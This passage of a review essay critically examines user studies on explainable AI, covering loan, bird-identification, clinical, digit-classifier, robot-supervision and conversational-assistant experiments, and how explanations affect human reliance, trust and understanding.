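The figures in the text and the table point in the same direction, but their levels differ widely. The text reports that people rejected most of the wrong advice, while the table shows that they followed most of it. The table's baseline is the hiring task, so a missing term for loans may explain part of the gap. A bank could not confidently use either set of figures to estimate how often its officers would be misled.

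The reversal is based on 133 decisions. If they were spread evenly over the four combinations of explanation and personality, each would have about 33, and the drop from 81 to 62 per cent would amount to about six decisions. The odds ratio for the interaction is 5.16, with a confidence interval from about 1.1 to 25. Neither half of the reversal is statistically significant on its own. The paper reports p = 0.10 for people with a low need for cognition, and p is about 0.2 for the others, estimated from the standard errors.

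The count seems too low. Each loan participant saw two applications with wrong, unconfident advice, so 146 people should have made 292 such decisions, even without counting any from hiring. The paper describes need for cognition as a median split in one place, a standardised score in another and "tails" in a third. If "tails" means that everyone in the middle was dropped, that would account for some of the missing decisions. The figure of 146 people is also hard to explain, because the loan experiment had 288 participants in six conditions, and two conditions of equal size would have had about 96.

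The loan experiment's statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between applications. The maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* accounted for both, because some mazes mislead more people than others. If everyone in the loan experiment saw the same two misjudged applications, one unusually persuasive SHAP chart could produce much of the effect.

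Neither original experiment found significant differences in accuracy by need for cognition, and Cau and Spano report that the maze researchers found no evidence that it changed over-reliance either. The reversal is an interesting hypothesis that needs testing on a new sample. Cau and Spano also suggest in their reanalysis that designers might withhold or reframe local explanations for analytical users when the model's confidence is low. But 133 decisions are too few to justify a bank sorting its officers by questionnaire.

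### Whether any explanation improves decisions

Looking for the best combination of explanations assumes that at least one of them helps. The loan experiment could test this because one of its six groups had no AI and another had the model's advice, confidence and accuracy but no explanation. Each of the other four groups saw a different style of explanation: similar past cases, feature contributions, rules, or counterfactuals, which state what change, such as a smaller loan, would alter the advice.

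Only the counterfactuals seem to have helped. Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals raised overall accuracy and, when the advice was right, also increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort. But people found them less understandable than the other styles, much as participants in the border experiment rated CRP lowest for clarity. Participants ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second and the information about the AI last.

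Other experiments have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports that explanations often made people accept more wrong advice in earlier studies, but it also cites exceptions. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighted features helped people accept right advice in a task with short texts, but had no significant effect when the advice was wrong. Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people spot wrong advice about images, while highlighted features had no significant effect. In a clinical experiment by Du and colleagues, results did not differ between these two styles.

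Some of the disagreement arises because many studies recorded people's decisions only after they received the AI's advice. Casolin and colleagues also recorded decisions before the advice.

### Combining highlighted features with examples

Casolin and colleagues' experiment tests the basic assumption that two explanations are better than one. It compares advice alone, advice with highlighted features, advice with examples, and advice with both. Features and examples are both local explanations, so the experiment does not test pairing a local explanation with a global one.

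The 274 participants named the species of birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They were students, other people at the university and online workers. The AI was right on seven of the 12 birds, and participants knew only that it did about as well as an average person. The feature explanation used SHAP to highlight parts of the photograph. The example explanation showed the two training photographs most similar to it in the network's representation, without naming their species. The combined version applied the SHAP highlighting to those photographs as well.

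The table includes relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong answer to right advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer against wrong advice). Casolin and colleagues calculated both for each person and averaged each across people, so that those who made more mistakes did not count more.

| | Advice only | Features | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
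| Accuracy after advice | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 7.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Relative self-reliance | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

In every group, including the one that saw no explanations, people with AI advice did better than they had alone and better than the AI alone, which was right 58 per cent of the time. The participants and the AI made different mistakes, and the participants could tell which answer to keep often enough to benefit from the advice.

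Explanations changed how people used the advice without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only highlighting. But they also gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Casolin and colleagues call the first result more appropriate reliance on the AI and the second less appropriate self-reliance. A simpler reading is that examples made people more willing to follow the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

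The combination did not beat examples alone on any measure by more than chance could explain. When the advice was right, the two were almost equal, at 50 and 49 per cent. When it was wrong, the drawbacks of the two explanations seem to have added up. Compared with advice alone, highlighting lowered self-reliance by about five points, examples by about ten, and both together by 16. The difference between examples and the combination could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if a second explanation made people more critical.

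This null result rules out more possible effects than the one from hiring. With about 68 people in each group, the gain in accuracy from the combined display was between 5 points lower and 2 points higher than from advice alone, and between 6 points lower and 2 points higher than from examples alone. Combining features with examples is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit in this task.

The same conclusion may not apply to global and local explanations. To keep their comparison fair, Casolin and colleagues chose features and examples that conveyed much the same information. Their combined display was therefore repetitive, and they suspect that it overloaded people. A loan officer, by contrast, can learn something from her ranking that she can't learn from the reasons for one refusal. The combinations with the best results so far, CRAFT's concepts with their locations and COViz with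 reward bars, also paired different kinds of information. Casolin and colleagues mention an experiment by Robbemond and colleagues in which combining different forms of presentation, instead of two visual ones, improved decisions.

#### Predicting the AI without deciding better

After the 12 birds, participants used only the explanations to predict what the AI would suggest for four more photographs. When the AI was wrong and both example photographs showed the species it would suggest, people who saw examples were about 34 percentage points more likely to predict its answer than people who saw highlighting. When the AI was right but only one example showed the suggested species, people who saw examples were 29 points less likely to do so.

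Two pictures of the same species make the answer almost obvious, so the task may have tested whether people could match birds. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that participants could work out what the AI was predicting without knowing why. The study also used only one photograph for each of the four combinations of right or wrong AI prediction and good or poor explanation, so something unusual about one bird could look like an effect of explanation quality.

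Even if the improvement in predictions is real, it did not lead to better decisions. The displays that helped people predict wrong suggestions also led them to accept more of them.

### Who benefits from the general picture

Most of these participants had no experience of the job they were simulating. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this is one reason results conflict. They sorted 37 user studies by who the users were, why they were analysing data and what the task involved, and found too little testing with the people the systems were meant for.

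Almost all the studies included a local explanation, because users had to accept or reject a particular recommendation. Results for global explanations were mixed. In some studies, model cards, which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use, increased trust and made users less likely to accept whatever the AI recommended. In others, adding model cards and a ranking of features had no effect. The survey counts both as global explanations, but an officer can learn when to be suspicious from a card that warns of poor results for self-employed applicants, and not from a ranking with income at the top.

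Ziadeh and Knoche expect domain experts to get more from global explanations than novices do, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They argue that an experienced clinician can choose a treatment from the patient's data without being told which items the model used, but cannot see from one patient how the model works overall. Their survey cites a single study for the claim, and its table does not list that study as having tested target users or people with domain expertise. Experts in Hohman and colleagues' study of data scientists also preferred global explanations, but their expertise was in models rather than in a domain such as medicine or lending. Some of the health workers in the EXMOS interviews, who did know the domain, asked for local explanations to plan care for particular patients.

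The kind of decision may matter as much as the person making it. Ziadeh and Knoche note that a clinician sometimes examines one patient to reach a diagnosis and sometimes examines many to judge the quality of care. A global explanation suits the second task, which involves looking for a pattern. It also suits a manager at the bank who is deciding whether to keep using the model for small businesses. For an officer with one file, the ranking is background, and rereading it for each applicant takes time without telling her anything new.

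According to Ziadeh and Knoche, users overloaded by extra material either accept the AI's recommendation to avoid the effort or stop using the system, and nobody yet understands why their reactions differ. A group average can hide both reactions, because more agreement from some people offsets less from others.

Loan officers could study the global explanation in training and again whenever the bank updates the model, then use only local explanations on individual files. This would give them the general picture without making them reread it for every file. The experiments on hiring, loans and birds did not test this arrangement. Each gave people a dozen decisions or fewer in a single sitting, so they also cannot show whether officers make better use of local explanations after a thousand files, once they have learned how the model tends to behave.

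## Whether trust rises, and whether it is deserved

A display can change a loan officer's trust in the model without changing her decisions. In the mushroom studies, displays changed people's decisions without reliably changing their stated trust. Many designers still want their displays to raise trust, and several studies use trust as the main outcome.

Whether higher trust is good depends on the model. Suppose officers rate their trust in each piece of advice from 1 to 5, and the model is right on 80 of 100 files.

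| | Trust in right advice | Trust in wrong advice | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.46 |
| Display B | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.62 |

Display A produces more trust, but officers using display B are better at judging when to withhold it. Trust calibration is researchers' term for how well trust matches trustworthiness. They can test it by comparing trust in right and wrong advice, or by checking whether people trust a better model more than a worse one. A study that reports only average trust cannot show whether the trust is deserved.

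### Choosing between two digit classifiers

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, 196 people recruited online imagined choosing their company's image classifier for handwritten digits. Ninety-six saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a display made by Unsupervised DeepView, a method that marks an image as uncertain if the model's confidence in its prediction is low or if someone may have altered the image to fool the model.

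The global part of the display was a map of the whole dataset, with one point per image, that showed how many of the model's predictions were uncertain. The local part was a set of example digits labelled "certain" or "uncertain". The pair is unusual because neither part shows how the model uses its input, so a viewer can't learn why a prediction is uncertain.

Everyone first compared two classifiers by their accuracy figures alone. One scored 99 per cent on one set of images but only 80 per cent on another, which suggests it had memorised the first set. The other scored 95 and 90 per cent. People trusted the second classifier more (p < 0.001), as the researchers had hoped. But it also had the higher average, 92.5 per cent compared with 89.5, so people could have chosen it without knowing anything about memorisation.

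The 100 people with the display then compared two more classifiers, which were equally accurate. One had few uncertain points on its map, and its uncertain predictions were for badly written digits. The other had many uncertain points, and its uncertain predictions were for clearly written digits. People trusted the first more, rating it 2.91 on average and the second 3.51 on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust. The difference was about half a standard deviation (p < 0.001).

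So people did trust the classifier that the researchers had designed to be better. But the researchers did not compare this trust with the classifiers' right and wrong answers on individual digits, and the map and the examples both favoured the same classifier. Thirty-six people said they had relied on the number of uncertain points, and 29 said they had relied on the examples. When two models are equally accurate, the one with more uncertain points may give a more accurate picture of its limits. A harder test would compare a model that has many sensible warnings with one that has a few senseless ones, because people who only counted uncertain points would choose the wrong model.

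The researchers take the fairly even split between the two clues as a sign that combining global and local explanations helps. The split shows that different people used different parts, but no group saw only the map or only the examples, so the study can't show whether anyone needed both.

Compared with accuracy figures alone, the display did not significantly improve satisfaction (p = 0.248) or trust (p = 0.933). On a separate set of items about mistrust, people were slightly more suspicious of the display. The paper calls this difference significant, but its p-value is 0.070. All these items asked about the explanation, for example whether it was misleading, so the answers are weak evidence about trust in the classifier.

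### Supervising a firefighting robot

*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared two kinds of explanation in a simulated rescue. Forty people, nearly all aged 19 to 24, worked with a robot that searched a burning building for victims. Before each difficult choice, such as whether to put out a fire or evacuate someone first, the robot scored how morally sensitive the decision was. If the score exceeded a threshold, the robot passed the decision to the human. The human could also take over a decision or hand one back.

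The 20 people in the baseline group received local explanations, often with a chart of how much each feature of the situation contributed to the score. The other 20 received a general rule instead. One rule was that when a victim is close to the fire and the temperature is above the threshold, the score stays below the robot's limit in 76.92 per cent of cases. The percentages are shares of the combinations of values that Pandeva tried, not of real fires.

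The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot's abilities (p = 0.42), trust in its morals (p = 0.32), satisfaction (p = 0.50) or how often they took over its decisions (p = 0.33). Pandeva concludes that the two kinds of explanation were comparably effective. But with 20 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so one kind could still be considerably better. The study also can't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

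No group was meant to see both kinds of explanation together, although the messages with general rules did include the score for the current case. In one of these messages, people read that the score was above the limit and that this happens in only 30.77 per cent of similar cases. A careful supervisor could learn from this that the situation was unusual, as the loan officer can by comparing the two sides of her screen. The supervisor could also take it as a sign that the robot had made a mistake.

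Trust was high in both groups, but Pandeva did not compare it with the correctness of the robot's decisions. She suggests that people may have trusted the robot, whatever it told them, because it acted competently and consistently throughout. A study of whether explanations help people withdraw trust when they should would need a robot that sometimes makes mistakes.

### Giving clinicians more and more detail

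*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested how trust changes as a display shows more information. Twenty-eight clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast scans as healthy, benign or malignant. They began without AI and then worked through four levels of support in a fixed order, with ten images at each level. The AI had been right 81 per cent of the time in earlier testing.

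| Level | What the display showed | Trust, out of 5 | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI's diagnosis | 3.03 | 73.6% |
| 2 | Also the probability of each diagnosis | 2.98 | 74.1% |
| 3 | Also the location of the tumour | 3.09 | 66.3% |
| 4 | Also areas of high and low confidence | 2.89 | 66.8% |

The figures in the table come from the paper's regression coefficients. Clinicians' trust in the AI did not change significantly at any level, even though their accuracy at levels 3 and 4 was about seven percentage points lower than at level 1 (p = 0.005 and 0.009). At level 4, they also took longer over each image and found the suggestions harder to understand.

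The extra detail may not have caused the mistakes. Everyone saw the levels in the same order, so the clinicians may have grown tired. A seven-point drop is also less than one image in ten, so a single difficult scan at level 3 could produce it. The paper gives the AI's overall accuracy but not its accuracy at each level.

Rezaeian and colleagues also report that clinicians' trust rose by 0.75 to 0.94 points once they had used the system. But the clinicians first rated their trust in AI in oncology or radiology generally, and later rated their trust in particular suggestions. A clinician who doubts AI as a whole can still accept a suggestion that matches what she sees on the scan. Trust in a suggestion correlated strongly with agreement with it (0.85), but clinicians can agree with a suggestion that is wrong. The researchers measured both trust and diagnostic accuracy, but they did not compare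 trust in right suggestions with trust in wrong ones.

This experiment shows that adding detail about a single case doesn't reliably raise trust, even among professionals doing a familiar task. It didn't test the effect of combining global and local explanations, because no participant saw a global one.

#### When the AI is confident

A companion paper on what appear to be the same 28 clinicians, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), compared images shown without a probability with images where the AI's top probability was below 90 per cent (low confidence) or at least 90 per cent (high confidence). Low confidence reduced trust by 0.16 points (p = 0.023). High confidence increased it by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.169), although the abstract states that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

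The abstract also links high confidence to over-reliance and lower accuracy. The reported drops in accuracy are 1.5 percentage points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). These figures imply that the second estimate is about 30 times less precise than the first, although the two conditions have almost equal precision for every other outcome. The two drops were probably swapped. If so, accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the AI was confident, not the reported 1.5.

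Over-reliance is still a doubtful explanation, because a clinician who copied an AI with 81 per cent accuracy would do better than the 74 per cent clinicians achieved at level 1. Copying could lower accuracy only if the AI's confident suggestions were wrong unusually often on these images, and the paper does not separate right suggestions from wrong ones.

### Confidence that outruns understanding

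People often think they understand something more deeply than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until a child asks how the teeth lock together. An explanation of an AI model can encourage this illusion, because a short list of reasons is easy to follow and seems complete.

Chromik and colleagues tested for an illusion of understanding in people who read local explanations made of feature attributions. According to Xuan and colleagues' summary, people inferred from these explanations how the model behaved in general and overestimated how well they understood it. Chromik (2021) concludes in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* that people without training in machine learning can develop illusory understanding when they read explanations.

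If people build a general picture of the model from local explanations anyway, a designer might do better to give them an accurate one by adding a global explanation. But a global panel makes the display look more complete, so people may feel they have nothing left to find out. That may have happened with Chromik's own paired interface for loan requests, where most people felt they understood which features mattered to the model but several were bad at predicting its output.

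A display can improve understanding and still make overconfidence worse. Suppose officers who see only local explanations expect to predict the model's advice correctly on six files out of ten, and get five right. With both local and global explanations, they expect to get eight right and get six. They understand the model better, but their overestimate has doubled from one file to two. An officer who thinks she can predict the model's advice on eight files out of ten has less reason to go back to the file when something looks odd.

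To detect this, researchers have to measure both how much people think they understand and how much they actually understand. The EXMOS study measured both and found no detectable change in either, but its combined display did not include local explanations.

### Asking an assistant for explanations

Some designers let users ask for explanations in conversation instead of putting them all on one screen. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each decided ten loan applications. The AI was right on seven of the ten. People made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again.

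One group saw the advice without explanations. The other four groups could choose among five kinds of explanation. One, a partial dependence plot, was global and showed how a feature affects the model's predictions in general. The others concerned the individual applicant: SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, the path through a decision tree, and a tool for trying out different values.

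The four groups received these explanations in different ways. The first used a dashboard with a tab for each kind. The second used a scripted assistant that offered questions to click on. The third used a similar assistant, which also reminded people of the three features they had considered most important and prompted them to compare these with the model's reasons. The fourth typed questions to an assistant based on the language model GPT-4, which chose the explanations and described them in its own words.

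| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted assistant | Assistant with reminders | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

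People followed the AI more with every way of offering explanations, but they also gave up many more of their own correct decisions when its advice was wrong, which lowered their relative self-reliance. The gain in relative AI reliance, which measures how often people switched from a wrong decision to correct advice, was less certain. Only the group with the scripted assistant scored higher on it than the group without explanations, and the overall difference between groups (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues had set.

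Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). Every group, including people who spent an hour with the language-model assistant, scored below the 70 per cent they would have achieved by following every recommendation.

That assistant had the most worrying results. People who used it switched to correct advice about as often as people with the dashboard, but when the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct decisions only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for dashboard users. Each person received only three wrong recommendations, so individual self-reliance scores are rough, but the difference between the groups is large. People with the assistant were also significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the model, judged by how well their top three matched the SHAP ranking. One possible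 reason is that the fluent text gave them less reason to study the charts.

Users of the language-model assistant gave up the most correct decisions, but their stated trust would not have revealed this. They tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, although that difference was not significant. People with the dashboard or either scripted assistant rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but did not differ significantly from them in how reliable they thought it was or in their general trust in it.

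He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the conversational assistant and the dashboard, although they state in the abstract that the assistant was better on both. They report no support for their hypothesis about understanding and only partial support for the one about trust.

They suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance. This is plausible, but they did not measure the illusion, which would have required comparing what people thought they understood with what they actually understood. People who felt they understood the system better also over-relied on it more. However, people already inclined to trust technology scored higher on perceived understanding, trust and reliance, so that inclination could explain the link.

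The experiment also can't isolate the effect of pairing global and local explanations, because all four groups with explanations could look at both. Users of the assistants had to view at least two types of explanation in each conversation, but both could be local. The researchers compared people's reliance on right and wrong advice, but they didn't make the same comparison for trust.

### Choosing a second explanation to prevent a misreading

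Supporters of pairing global and local explanations can reply that the designers of these displays added material without considering what people were likely to misunderstand. The supporters' case begins with evidence that even accurate explanations mislead people about what is left out.

Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They trained two simple models on diabetes data, with measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), and explained them in four ways. For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, one statement said that a higher BMI and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. The right answer for people shown a chart of each feature's overall importance was "cannot infer", because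 the chart does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

| Explanation | Understood what it showed | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall importance of each feature | 68% | about 20% |
| Chart of how two features change one prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The full model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the paper's regression coefficients. Guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent, and people scored below that on the limits of every explanation except the counterfactual. Some may have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer", which can feel like giving up. Even so, people least often recognised the limits of the two explanations they understood best. People who drew an unjustified conclusion were also more confident than people who saw that no conclusion was justified.

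The study showed each explanation alone, for a different disease, so it did not test whether adding a second explanation would have helped. It also did not measure trust.

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) build their argument for pairing explanations on this study. They describe a doctor who uses a model to predict diabetes risk and sees an explanation for one patient. If glucose counts most for this patient, the doctor may conclude that it counts most for everyone. The designer could add a warning that the explanation applies only to this patient. But Xuan and colleagues argue that a designer can't list everything an explanation leaves out, and that a warning doesn't tell the doctor what is true of the other patients.

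Their alternative is to add a complementary explanation, chosen to address likely misunderstandings of the first. The designer first works out what the original explanation shows and what people may wrongly infer from it. The second explanation should add new information, offer a broader or more detailed view, avoid repetition, and share enough with the first for people to connect the two. By these criteria, a ranking of features across all patients could complement the doctor's local explanation, because it would show directly whether glucose is usually the most important factor.

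The framework does not favour every pairing of global and local explanations. For example, Xuan and colleagues consider a global ranking and a counterfactual an incoherent pair. The ranking shows average importance, while the counterfactual shows changes to one patient's values, so people may not be able to connect them.

Their most detailed example pairs two local explanations for a patient at risk of a heart attack. Feature attributions show that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the patient may think that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that the prediction would change if he lowered his blood pressure and exercised more. On its own, the counterfactual could make him think that blood pressure and exercise were the main causes, but the attributions prevent that mistake.

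They also propose a way to measure how well two explanations fit together. If H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, the information it adds is

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y).

If a second explanation contains five facts and two of them also appear in the first, it adds three. An explanation with five entirely new facts would add more, but the framework ranks it lower because it would have nothing in common with the first to connect them. A designer therefore can't simply choose the pair with the highest value, and the paper doesn't specify how much overlap is best. It also doesn't settle how to count information, though it suggests measures such as length or the number of new concepts. For now, a designer can use the formula to think about overlap but not to choose a pair.

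User data support the claim that people read too much into single explanations, but do not yet support the claim that adding a well-chosen second explanation prevents this. Xuan and colleagues leave a user study of complementary explanations for future work, including a comparison with simple warnings and a check on trust and mental effort.

The earlier results also suggest caution about the diabetes example. A global ranking would correct the doctor's first mistake, but people recognised the limits of this kind of explanation least often. She might learn from the ranking that glucose is not the most important factor for every patient, then wrongly infer that a higher BMI always raises the predicted risk. A fair test would show three groups of doctors the patient's explanation alone, with a warning, or with the ranking, and ask every group about both mistakes.
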